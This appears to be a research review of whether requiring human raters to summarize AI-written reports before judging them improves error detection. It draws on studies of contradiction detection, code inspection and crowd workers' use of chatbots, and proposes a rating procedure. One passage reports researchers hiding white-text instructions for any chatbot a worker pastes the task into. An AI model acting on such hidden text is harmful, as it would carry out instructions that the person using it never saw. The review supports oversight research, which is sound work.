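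Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, give some reason to expect summaries like these. Their participants read short paragraphs containing two contradictory statements, and many missed the contradiction. When these participants later recalled the paragraphs, they often remembered only one of the two statements or neither, or explained the contradiction away.

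Otero and Kintsch reproduced this pattern in a simulation based on Kintsch's theory of comprehension. In their account, readers who miss a contradiction comprehend normally but believe too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text, or in what they thought beforehand, so a statement that doesn't fit has little influence on what they remember. This complicates the theory behind delayed summaries, which relies on details fading while the situation model persists. A rater may forget the detail that would have exposed an error and retain a situation model that is more consistent than the report itself.

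The study suggests that a coherent summary is poor evidence that the report is coherent. It doesn't show that recalling or summarizing a text makes people miss more errors, because participants took the recall test after they had already missed the contradiction.

### Explaining a conflict away

*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) provides more direct evidence that a task can make conflicts harder to see. In its five experiments, people who had explained an inconsistency were afterwards less likely to detect it.

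Take these two invented statements:

> Deliveries from the new supplier arrive within two days. In March, a delivery took nine days.

If asked how both statements could be true, most people would quickly suggest a strike or a snowstorm. That explanation removes the inconsistency by changing the meaning of the first statement from "deliveries arrive within two days" to "deliveries normally arrive within two days". Khemlani and Johnson-Laird attribute their results to this kind of reinterpretation, in which people treat a general statement as a rule that allows exceptions.

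Thinking about the conflicting statements was not enough to produce the effect. Control groups that judged which of the events was more surprising, or justified such a judgment, did not become worse at detecting inconsistencies. In the last experiment, each participant did all the tasks, so differences between groups of people can't have caused the effect. The researchers also ruled out that participants were giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

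In everyday life, inventing an explanation for a late delivery, such as a strike, is often sensible because it may well be true. But a rater has to judge the report as written. If the report gives a delivery time of at most two days with no exceptions, a manager who relies on it may run out of a drug.

The participants explained pairs of statements, which is much simpler than explaining a long report to oneself. But the self-explanation instruction used by Griffin and colleagues could invite the same mistake. Readers have to explain how each paragraph relates to earlier ones, and a reader who assumes the text is correct, as is reasonable with a textbook, will look for a way to make them fit. Raters might do better if they also had to check whether each paragraph conflicts with anything earlier, although this is a guess based on the mechanism that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird propose.

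### Explanations and exceptions

Explaining can also lead people to pay less attention to facts that don't fit a pattern. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a unique colour, so a participant could get every answer right by memorizing the colours. The types also followed a pattern, with Daxes generally suited to cold climates (one "drives on glaciers") and Kezes to hot ones (one "drives in jungles"). The pattern held for all ten vehicles for some participants, but for only eight of the ten for others.

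After each answer, the participants saw the correct type. Half of them then explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to that type, while the other half said whatever they were thinking.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly in any of the 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers learned a little faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In both cases, the explainers knew the climate features better and the colours worse by the end.

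In a second experiment, 164 participants learned which of ten fictional people often gave to charity. This time the comparison group expected to explain the answers later, but did not do so while learning. Explaining made no difference when patterns in age and personality predicted every answer. When the patterns had exceptions, explainers made more errors (d = .54), particularly on the fictional people who didn't fit. They still made more of these errors in the fifth and last round, after the experimenters had shown them the right answer each time.

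An error in an AI system's output often looks like one of these exceptions, such as a single figure that conflicts with an otherwise sensible argument. Someone who has just explained to themselves how the argument works may be inclined to overlook that figure. Williams and colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Kuhn and Katz in which students who had explained causal claims were more likely to justify such claims later by describing how they might work, ignoring evidence on whether the supposed cause and effect were correlated. A rater could make the same mistake with a report that gives a plausible mechanism but weak data.

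However, learning to sort vehicles is quite different from reading a report. The participants had to remember individual features, and nobody asked them to look for errors. The results make it plausible that self-explanation could cause raters to miss mistakes, but they don't give a useful estimate of how often this would happen.

Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, later studied a case where a pattern without exceptions was available. Online participants learned which of eight imaginary creatures ate flies and which ate crabs. The direction of the creatures' snouts accounted for all eight diets but was harder to notice than their habitat, which accounted for only six. In two experiments, participants who explained each creature's diet found the snout rule more often than participants who wrote down their thoughts.

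The evidence is not strong, because both results were only just statistically significant and the researchers excluded 28% of the participants in the first experiment and 37% in the second, mostly for failing checks of attention or memory. But the finding helps make sense of the one from 2013. Explainers seem dissatisfied with a pattern that has exceptions and keep looking for a better one, which helps if one exists. In the 2013 experiments, no broad pattern covered the exceptions, and explaining made people do worse.

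The same could be true of reports. Explaining a report may help a rater see how a figure that looks odd but is correct fits with the rest. But if the figure is wrong, it may not fit at all, and a rater determined to make sense of it could end up with a false explanation.

### Explaining and confidence

Explaining something can make people more or less confident, depending on what they explain. Rozenblit and Keil reported in 2002 that people thought they understood everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets, much better than they did. After trying to write out step by step how a device works, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people were overconfident at first partly because they confuse what they can work out while looking at an object with what they know without it. A rater with a report open could make the same mistake.

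Koehler's 1991 review described the opposite effect. In the experiments it covered, people who explained why a hypothesis might be true, or imagined that it was, usually became more confident that it was true. Koehler proposed that people have to treat a hypothesis as true for the moment to explain it, and that this affects how they then see the evidence.

These findings don't contradict each other. Rozenblit and Keil measured confidence in one's own understanding of a mechanism, while Koehler examined confidence that a claim is true. A rater who explains the hospital report might become less sure that they understand its cost calculations but more convinced that the hospital should switch suppliers. Only the first change would make them more cautious about signing off.

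Explaining a report may lower raters' confidence in their own understanding less than explaining a zipper would. People who try to explain a zipper have to produce the explanation themselves and soon discover what is missing. A rater has just read a fluent explanation and can repeat much of it. In the 2010 summary experiment, students rated their understanding slightly lower after writing a summary, but that is very different from realizing that a report is wrong.

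The wording of the task could therefore matter a good deal. Asking raters to explain how the report gets from its evidence to its recommendation resembles the zipper task, and may reveal that they can't. Asking them to explain why the recommendation is right is more like the tasks in Koehler's review, and may persuade them that it is. If Koehler's interpretation is correct, asking them to explain why it might be wrong would make them more likely to reject it whether or not it is sound, so they would catch more errors but also send back more good reports.

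## Studies of reviewers who must write something before they judge

One experiment would answer most of these questions. Researchers would put known mistakes (seeded errors) into some of a set of AI reports and ask half of the raters to write a summary or an explanation of each report before giving a verdict. They would count the errors each half caught and the sound reports each half rejected. A brief search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no such experiment with raters, code reviewers or anyone else who approves AI output, though someone may have run one that the search missed.

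Two studies from 2026 use part of this design. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants read pieces of computer code, sometimes with an AI assistant. They then lost access to the assistant and answered four multiple-choice questions about how to maintain the code, what it did overall, what it would do when run, and how it was structured. An organisation could require raters to pass a similar quiz before signing off. But the experiment used the questions only to measure understanding, so it doesn't show whether answering them would improve verdicts. The code stayed on the screen during the quiz, so the researchers had to limit the quiz to between two and three minutes to discourage participants from skipping the reading and looking up each answer.

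The other study is closer to what raters do. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists scored 200 summaries of medical research, some by AI systems and some by human experts, and gave written reasons for their scores. This took more than 120 hours, an average of at least 36 minutes per summary, though some of that time was spent marking about nine concepts in each. They entered every score but left 13 of the 150 boxes for reasons empty. All ten specialists had to give reasons, so there is no way to tell whether writing them improved the scores.

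The rest of the evidence comes from people who judge search results, inspect code or make decisions with advice from an AI system. In each case a writing step could help for at least three reasons. It could reveal gaps in the reviewer's understanding, as a delayed summary does for students. It could slow down someone who would otherwise skim. It could also make reviewers answerable to others by leaving something a colleague can check. An organisation would want to know which reason matters most. If the benefit comes from slowing down, a timer that blocks early verdicts would work as well as a summary. If it comes from being answerable, the organisation would have to make sure someone reads the summaries.

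### Quoting the evidence for a verdict

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for a few cents each. Each worker read what someone was searching for, such as organizations that offer dogs for adoption, then rated a web page on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant".

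There were three versions of the task:

- In the plain version, workers only gave a rating.
- In the quotation version, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the rating. If nothing in the text supported it, as on a page made up mostly of pictures, they typed a fixed phrase instead. This happened in about 10% of cases.
- In the review version, one worker rated the page and supplied a quotation. Four other workers then saw the page, the rating and the quotation. Each of them kept or changed the rating and explained why in their own words.

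Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers compared their ratings with those of assessors from TREC, a long-running American programme for evaluating search engines. The percentages below show how often workers were right about whether a page was relevant, ignoring the finer distinctions on the scale:

| Version | Smallest team | Five workers, majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
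| Plain | 65% (one worker) | 84% |
| Quotation | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Review | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% |

In the quotation version, the researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came from having to supply one.

Quoting took experienced workers very little extra time. Those who had done at least 20 of the tasks averaged 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 without, although newcomers needed longer to get used to quoting. Three workers who quoted were right almost 90% of the time and took about 87 seconds in total, while five who only rated were right less often and took about 135 seconds.

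Raters can't expect the same improvement on a long report for so little extra work. A worker judging a web page can often find one passage that shows it is relevant, and has then done most of the job, but no single passage shows that a report is sound. A rater could quote three excellent sentences from page 2 and approve a report with a serious mistake on page 21. A quotation requirement makes more sense for rejections, because the rater could quote the mistake itself. Even for shorter texts, the extra work can be greater. In an earlier project by Zaidan and colleagues, trusted annotators took twice as long when they also marked the words in film reviews that showed whether the reviewer liked the film.

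### How much of the improvement is real

The 15-point difference between single workers may be an overestimate, because the 65% is hard to reconcile with the other results. If each of five workers had an independent 65% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 76% of the time, and shared mistakes would usually lower that figure, but the majority was actually right 84% of the time. The researchers took the majority vote on the four-point scale before reducing the scale to two categories, which may account for some of the discrepancy. The difference between groups of five, 84% and 92%, is probably more reliable.

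Part of the improvement may also have come from different workers doing the task. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a longer report on the same experiment, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) point out that both versions paid five cents. Some workers may have expected the quotation task to take longer and so avoided it, given up on it or rushed through it.

Avoidance alone could produce a large difference. Suppose half of the plain ratings came from people who guessed and were right 50% of the time, and half came from careful people who were right 80% of the time. Average accuracy would be 65%. If every guesser avoided the quotation task, the average would rise to 80% without anyone judging better.

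The real situation can't have been that extreme, because two workers on the plain task agreed about 80% of the time, and with that many guessers they would have agreed at most 63% of the time. But a milder version is quite possible, and it would matter for an organisation with a fixed staff of raters, where a quotation requirement can't improve the work by keeping careless raters away unless they resign.

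All of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. They saw the same pattern in a pilot study with 70 other pages. The workers in that study agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but none of them agreed with the official assessors. The researchers never found out why, because the assessors had left no reasons for their ratings. This is a good practical argument for asking raters to give reasons, even if doing so doesn't improve their verdicts.

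### What a second reader can see

One published example suggests that giving a supporting quotation may not keep a worker from misjudging a page, but may help a reviewer correct the rating. A worker rated a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, even though the supporting quotation said that all the dogs on the page needed a new home and ended with a link to the adoption fees. A reviewer changed the rating to "Definitely Relevant".

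Copying those sentences evidently didn't make the first worker notice that they contradicted the rating. This fits the theory behind delayed summaries, which predicts that copying from an open page reveals little about one's own understanding. But the copied sentences made the mistake obvious to the next person.

Four second-stage reviewers, with their verdicts combined, apparently corrected 82% of the first worker's errors and introduced none. McDonnell and colleagues attribute this to "the second-stage reviewer", but accuracy in that comparison rose from 78% to 96%, which matches the result for four reviewers. With one reviewer it reached only 85%, a net reduction in errors of about a third.

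The reviewers also agreed with each other more than workers in the other versions did, but all four had seen the same first rating and quotation, either of which could have pulled them towards the same answer. However, they were also more accurate than five workers who had quoted independently (96% compared with 92%), so they were not just repeating the first worker.

It is unclear how much the reviewers' own writing contributed. Every reviewer had to explain their verdict, so there was no group that reviewed without writing. The verdict also came before the explanation on the form, so some reviewers may have decided before they started writing.

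### Justifications in the worker's own words

A summary, like a free-text justification, is in the rater's own words. Studies of free-text justifications are less encouraging than the quotation study, and Kutlu and colleagues describe several of these studies.

Chang and colleagues (2017) had workers label images, justify their labels where they disagreed with others, and then read the other workers' explanations. Asking for justifications did not make the labels more accurate unless the researchers also used what the workers had written.

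In a study by Drapeau and colleagues (2016), workers labelled pieces of text and justified their answers using the guidelines from their training. They then saw an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. This procedure generally produced more accurate labels, but it cost more. With a fixed budget, the researchers got better results by hiring additional workers who did not justify their answers. The procedure's benefit may have come mainly from reading the opposing argument rather than from writing the justification.

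Alonso (2009) reported that when comments were compulsory, many workers submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. Raters with a queue of reports would be tempted to do the same, for example by writing "clear and well argued", which fits almost any report an AI system produces.

Kutlu and colleagues prefer quotations partly because a computer can check whether the quoted sentences appear on the page. If workers take more care when they expect their work to be checked, that could explain why quotations helped and the justifications in Chang's study did not. But Kutlu's workers judged web pages while Chang's labelled images, and the studies differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

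### Working out what code does before checking it

Software inspectors have long used code reading by stepwise abstraction, which requires much more thought than copying a quotation. An inspector works out and describes what each small part of a program does, combines these descriptions into a description of the whole program, and then compares that description with the specification, which states what the program should do.

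Basili and Selby (1985; journal version 1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested this method on small programs with known faults. One program, which handled lists, had a routine called ISEMPTY that was meant to check whether a list was empty but answered "true" for a list with one element. An inspector who relies on the name will assume the routine is correct, whereas one who works out its behaviour will arrive at something like "answers true when there is one element left", which clearly doesn't match the specification.

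This is similar to a summary, except that code inspectors have a separate specification to check their reading against. They can still misread the code in a way that makes it fit the specification, especially if they read the specification first. A rater who unconsciously repairs a report's mistakes while summarizing it has nothing to compare the summary with.

The most relevant participants were 32 professional programmers at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, a contractor, with an average of ten years' experience. Each programmer checked three programs of between about 150 and 370 lines, using a different method for each:

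- With code reading, they had the code and the specification but could not run the program.
- With functional testing, they had the specification and ran the program on inputs of their choice, without seeing the code.
- With structural testing, they read the code and chose inputs that would run every statement at least once. They received the specification afterwards and compared it with the program's output.

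The professionals had these results:

| Method | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour | Correlation between estimated and actual share of faults found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 | .79 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 | Not reliably above zero |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 | .57 |

The published differences imply that code readers found about 60% of a program's faults, while testers averaged about 45% across the two kinds of testing. Total time did not differ reliably between the methods and averaged two and three-quarter hours per program. Code reading was more effective even though the professionals had mostly used functional testing in their own work. But code readers still missed about 40% of the faults in programs only a few pages long.

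Basili and Selby had run the same comparison with two groups of advanced students. In one group of 29, code reading and functional testing did equally well, and both outperformed structural testing. In the other group, of 13, no method was reliably better than the others. Stepwise abstraction may therefore need more practice than the students had.

Code readers were best at finding interface faults, which arise when one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers were best at finding faults in control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps. The interface result is promising for raters, because describing a whole program, like summarizing a whole report, requires connecting distant parts.

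The experiment's main weakness for this report is that no group read the code without using stepwise abstraction. Code reading may have beaten testing because of the abstraction, or only because the inspectors saw every line of the code together with the specification. The description of the procedure also doesn't mention any requirement to write the abstractions down.

### Knowing how many faults remain

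After each session, the professionals estimated what percentage of the program's faults they had found. These estimates, shown in the last column of the table, are the closest this section comes to a measure of monitoring accuracy. Code readers who gave higher estimates had usually found a larger share of the faults.

The .79 correlation is not comparable with those from student experiments, because it compares different people who checked different programs. Part of it may also reflect inspectors noticing that some programs were easier than others. But functional testers checked the same programs, and their estimates did not predict their results, so differences in difficulty can't fully explain the correlation.

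Perhaps the code readers knew which parts of the program they could not describe. A simpler explanation is that the functional testers, who never saw the code, had little basis for guessing how many faults they had not yet triggered.

Testers also overlooked visible faults. When the inputs they had chosen made a faulty program produce wrong output, they reported only about 70% of the faults the output revealed. They had the information they needed, like the readers who remembered both halves of a contradiction but never compared them.

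The programmers were also overconfident. Averaged over all three methods, they thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found 50%. The report doesn't break this down by method, so the code readers may have been less overconfident than the testers. But a correlation of .79 doesn't show that they were, because overestimating by a constant amount wouldn't change the correlation.

### Checklists

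Dunsmore, Roper and Wood made a fairer comparison in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* (2003), because all of their inspectors read code. They were interested in delocalization, where the information needed to understand one piece of code is scattered across many others. It is common in object-oriented programs, which consist of many small units that call each other.

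In one method, inspectors used a checklist of typical problems in such programs. In another, they had to reconstruct specifications from the code, much as in stepwise abstraction. In the third, they followed the code through a typical use of the program.

The checklist was the most effective method overall, although the reconstruction method seemed to handle delocalization better. *Further investigations into the development and evaluation of reading techniques*, an earlier conference paper on this work, also reports that the checklist did best and that the three methods differed significantly in the number of defects found.

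This result counts against the idea that reviewers should always explain or summarize first, because reconstructing a specification is a demanding version of that task and it did worse than a list of questions. It also fits the earlier finding that people notice inconsistencies better when a question directs them to the right place. The researchers had designed their checklist around problems they had identified in object-oriented inspections, so they knew roughly where the difficulties would be.

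A checklist may be the better choice for an organisation that has collected many examples of its AI system's mistakes. It could include questions such as "Do the figures in the conclusion match the ones in the tables?" An organisation with a new system wouldn't know what to put on the list. A checklist is also unlikely to catch a reasoning flaw that its writer didn't anticipate, and reconstructing the argument is more likely to catch one.

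A rater could also combine the two methods by summarizing a report before using the checklist, or the checklist could include an item on whether the rater can say how the evidence supports the conclusion. Neither paper combined them, so this is only a suggestion.

### Reviewing code written by AI

More recent evidence on code review is self-reported. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) includes a survey of 203 developers who use AI agents to write code. Of these, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% reported difficulty reviewing large changes or changes that affected several files. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not a challenge.

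When asked how they reviewed the output, 63% of developers said they compared it with the requirements, and 53% said they concentrated on understanding the approach behind the changes. These practices resemble the two halves of stepwise abstraction, but developers can do them separately and in their heads. A reviewer who compares code with the requirements before working out what the code does may interpret it as doing what the requirements specify.

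Reviewers are also short of time. Of the developers who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. A compulsory summary would leave them less time for reading, and they might read less carefully. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment spent nearly three hours on a program of a few hundred lines, and hardly any organisation could spend that long on everything an AI agent writes.

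The survey shows what developers find hard, but it can't measure how many errors they miss. If developers are as unaware of the errors they miss as the students in the 1982 study were of missed contradictions, the 49% who did not report difficulty with plausible-looking code may be no better at finding problems in it.

### Making people think before they accept AI advice

Other studies address overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI system's suggestion when it is wrong. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this tendency, such as having people answer before they see the system's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

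The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people had to consider explicitly why an AI suggestion might be wrong. They relied on wrong suggestions less than people who only saw the system's explanation did, but the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that people found frustrating, complicated or cumbersome.

Explanations from the AI system are less reliable. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they can make people more likely to accept a suggestion even when it is wrong. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. Long reports often don't meet that condition. To check whether a hospital should change its drug supplier, a rater may have to redo much of the analysis, and the report's explanation won't make that work much easier.

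Forcing steps don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of whether a person is likely to become violent. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced the bias from the AI system's recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If this holds more widely, a compulsory summary would help least with the raters who are most inclined to skim.

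People in these experiments could reasonably be asked to guess how dangerous a patient was before seeing the computer's estimate, but a rater can't write a thirty-page report before reading the AI system's version. The closest equivalent would be to note in advance what a good report would have to establish. *AI Watchdog* describes the evidence in favour of forcing steps as coming from single decisions, so that evidence shows little about how people would respond to the same step in report after report. They may get used to it and stop thinking about it.

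Having to list reasons against a suggestion may also reduce overreliance without improving judgment, because people may reject more suggestions, good and bad. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the stricter steps improved the quality of decisions, which suggests that they did more than increase rejections. An experiment with raters would have to report errors caught and sound reports rejected separately.

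### Separating gaps, time and accountability

None of these studies can fully separate the three ways a writing step might help, but some make particular explanations less likely.

Extra time alone doesn't seem to explain the results for quotations. Experienced workers took only two seconds longer with a quotation, which seems too little to improve accuracy by 8 to 15 points. But the accuracy figures include newcomers, who made about half of the judgments and did slow down more. A comparison restricted to experienced workers would have settled the matter. In the programming experiment, too, code readers found more faults than testers in about the same total time, so how they spent the time seems to have mattered more than the amount.

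Accountability is a strong candidate explanation for the improvement in the quotation study. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that workers may have thought harder because they had to find a supporting passage, and that they may have been less tempted to cheat because someone could check it. Either would produce the same improvement. An experimenter could separate the two by promising some workers that nobody would see their quotations, but this study had no such group.

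Basili and Selby's experiment comes closest to holding accountability constant. The same professionals used all three methods and were apparently equally answerable for each, so a fear of being caught can't easily explain the advantage of code reading. But the methods differed in so many other ways that the experiment doesn't show that the advantage came from better insight into what the programmer had not understood.

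The comparison between checklists and reconstructed specifications is a better test of whether reconstruction itself is useful, because all the inspectors read code. They found more defects with a good checklist than by reconstructing specifications. But the inspectors who reconstructed specifications could still have had a better idea of what they had missed and when to ask for help.

A forcing step, such as requiring people to answer before they see the AI system's suggestion, could help for at least two reasons. It makes them spend time on the problem, and it may also show them that they don't know the answer. Comparing them with a group that only waited for the same length of time would help to separate the two effects. If waiting worked equally well, the benefit would have little to do with understanding.

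The explanation that summaries help raters by showing them what they have not understood therefore rests almost entirely on the student experiments. The reviewers in this section gave verdicts or listed faults, and there is no sign that anyone asked them how well they had understood what they were checking. The closest measure was the programmers' estimates of how many faults they had found. If a summary requirement did improve raters' verdicts, an organisation would have more reason, from these studies, to credit the chance that somebody might read the summary than anything the rater learned by writing it.

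## A summarize-first rating procedure and a trial to test it

A rating procedure should use delayed summaries to find the parts of a report that a rater has not understood, and should guard against tidy summaries that hide a flaw. Most steps of the procedure proposed below have some support from experiments on students or reviewers, but nobody appears to have tested them together, or with raters.

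1. The organisation tells the rater what the verdict has to answer, such as "Could you explain how the evidence leads to the recommendation?" and "Does any part conflict with another?" It adds two or three sample questions about other reports, because a description without samples did not help Brasfield's students.
2. The rater reads the report without any extra task, since explaining a text during a first reading may overload some readers and may lead them to explain conflicts away.
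3. They close the report and do other work for a few minutes, so that the wording fades. A two-minute word search was enough for the Idaho State students, although their texts were very short. Reading the next report in the queue would also do, unless the two are so similar that the rater mixes them up.
4. They write five keywords, or three sentences giving the main claim and its support, from memory. Keywords are quicker and suit short outputs. Three sentences suit a report that argues for something, because the rater has to connect the evidence to the conclusion.
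5. With only the headings in view, they estimate how many of five questions about each part they could answer. The organisation can check such a number against a real quiz later, which it can't do with a rating of "good".
6. They reopen the report and reread the weakest third of it, or refer those parts to someone who knows the field. A fixed share avoids the need for a cutoff, which overconfidence would distort. They also compare their summary with the report and mark anything they added or left out, because that may be where they smoothed over a flaw.
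7. They score the report and give the page of any error.

The fifth step is the least certain. Students in the experiments ranked separate texts, and they did badly when all the texts came from one textbook. The parts of a single report overlap at least as much as those texts did. If raters cannot rank parts, they could still rank whole reports and reread the ones they understood least.

### A filled-in example

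Suppose an AI system has written a twelve-page report on whether a town should keep its buses free after a trial. It recommends free buses because they will take 2,000 car trips a day off the roads. A rater's form might look like this:

| Step | Rater's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Summary from memory | The town should keep buses free because this will cut car traffic. The trial added 2,000 bus trips a day. I can't remember how the report gets from bus trips to cars. |
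| Ridership, pages 2–4 | 4 out of 5 |
| Costs, pages 5–7 | 3 out of 5 |
| Passenger survey, pages 8–9 | 3 out of 5 |
| Effect on traffic, pages 10–12 | 1 out of 5 |
| Reread | Pages 10–12. The report subtracts one car trip for every new bus trip. But according to the survey on page 8, people used to make 70% of the new trips on foot or by bicycle. |
| Verdict | Send back. At most 600 of the 2,000 new bus trips can have replaced car trips. |

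The summary didn't reveal the error. It revealed a missing step, which sent the rater to the right pages with a specific question.

Another rater might write, "The trial added 2,000 bus trips a day, so it took 2,000 cars off the road." This repeats the report's mistake, but because it was easy to write, the rater would probably give the traffic pages a high rating, reread something else and approve the report. Comparing the summary with the report wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both contain it. The question about conflicts between parts might help, if the rater takes it seriously enough to compare the traffic pages with the survey.

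### Signs that the procedure is failing

An organisation could find out fairly cheaply whether raters are only going through the motions.

The first check is for summaries that copy the report's opening. AI reports often begin with their own summary, and a rater who repeats it has shown only that they read the first page. A computer can find the longest run of text that a rater's summary shares with the report. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used this measure to see how much crowd workers had copied from the texts they were summarizing. This measure won't catch a rater who paraphrases the opening, so someone should also check whether the summaries mention anything from later pages.

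Ratings of understanding that never vary are another bad sign. If a rater gives every part 4 out of 5, the ratings don't identify a weakest part to reread. Asking the rater to rank the parts would force a choice, but that choice may be little better than random.

The organisation should also log whether raters reopen the report, because the summary doesn't help if a rater rates their understanding of a part as 1 out of 5 and then approves the report without looking at it again.

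Finally, writing a summary may never change a rater's verdict. To measure this, raters could give a provisional verdict before the summary on a small sample of reports, since doing so on every report might commit them to their first impression. If verdicts don't change, the summaries may not be helping, or most of the reports may be sound. An organisation can distinguish between these by including a few reports with deliberately inserted errors.

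*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, used several checks of this kind. Annotators had to write explanations of a minimum length. A language model scored how specific the explanations were, and the researchers reviewed annotators it often flagged. They also tracked how long people took and dropped clearly rushed cases. These checks can remove careless work, but a long and specific explanation may still come from someone who didn't understand the text, or from a chatbot.

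### Summaries written by a language model

A rater can paste the report into a chatbot and submit the summary it writes. The organisation would then have a good summary, but the rater would not have tried to recall the report and so would have learned nothing about how well they understood it.

Crowd workers were using language models to help write summaries within months of ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. Using a classifier trained to detect model-written text, the researchers estimated that workers had used language models for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries.

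The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a similar share, about a third, among 168 workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. They then tried to prevent it in an experiment with 720 workers, with these estimates of how many summaries came from a model:

| Instruction | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
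| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect ("in your own words") | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The indirect wording, which many rating forms would probably use, had no reliable effect. A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the rate by just over 40%.

In the same experiment, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than human ones did (40% against 31%), so an organisation that graded summaries for quality would reward raters who had a model write theirs. Of 31 workers caught by strong evidence, such as text from ChatGPT's interface left in the summary, only 11 admitted to using a model.

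These figures are three years old, and newer ones vary widely with the task and the website. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) have the best data, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched the histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and that share did not detectably rise over the period.

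That period includes July 2023, when about a third of the medical summaries on the same website seemed to come from a model. The two studies used different methods and different people, but the gap is so large that the difference in tasks must explain much of it. Most research submissions don't require a summary, which is tedious to write but takes a chatbot seconds, so the 1% figure is probably too low for a procedure that requires one. The figure also leaves out other AI services, which most of these workers used too.

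For written survey answers, estimates from Prolific fall between these two figures, but Mechanical Turk looks far worse. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk as likely users of a language model. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the share at about 9% of 928 Prolific participants, even though the researchers tried to deter language model use.

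There are only anecdotes about how often people paid to rate AI output use AI to do it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI in that work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an IBTimes Australia article that retells the story, says one worker claimed that colleagues used AI "all the time". *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that one of the people hired to compare AI-written research plans was caught using a language model in a pilot. The researchers added warnings, as well as instructions in white text that a person would not see but a chatbot would receive if someone pasted in the task.

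### What reduces it

Asking participants directly not to use AI takes little effort. Xu and Malkin explained to another 50 Prolific participants why they needed real people's opinions, and asked them to agree not to use AI. They flagged none of this group, compared with 8% without the request, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The request also made some AI agents that fill in web pages by themselves less likely to complete the survey. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's agent completed it in 17 of 30 attempts without the request and in none with it, while Perplexity's fell from 21 of 30 to 7.

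However, a direct request may make summaries less complete. In the 2023 experiment, summaries that appeared to be written by humans kept fewer of the essential keywords when workers had received such a request. This matters less for raters, because they can still see what they have forgotten from their own incomplete summaries.

Blocking copy and paste looks less attractive. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin found that at least 27% of participants still seemed to use a model when they could not paste, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Blocking also removes the best evidence of model use, the pasting itself, so they recommend allowing pasting and recording it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) combined an explicit ban with a similar check, which flagged annotators who selected and copied text, and also blocked automated browser agents.

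Speed is a less reliable clue to model use than people think. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by a model, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected model users took longer than other participants (a median of about ten minutes against six), although the difference was not statistically reliable.

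Reviewing each rater's work across many reports should work better than inspecting summaries one at a time. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. These workers had little reason to stop, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were made under instructions that clearly banned AI.

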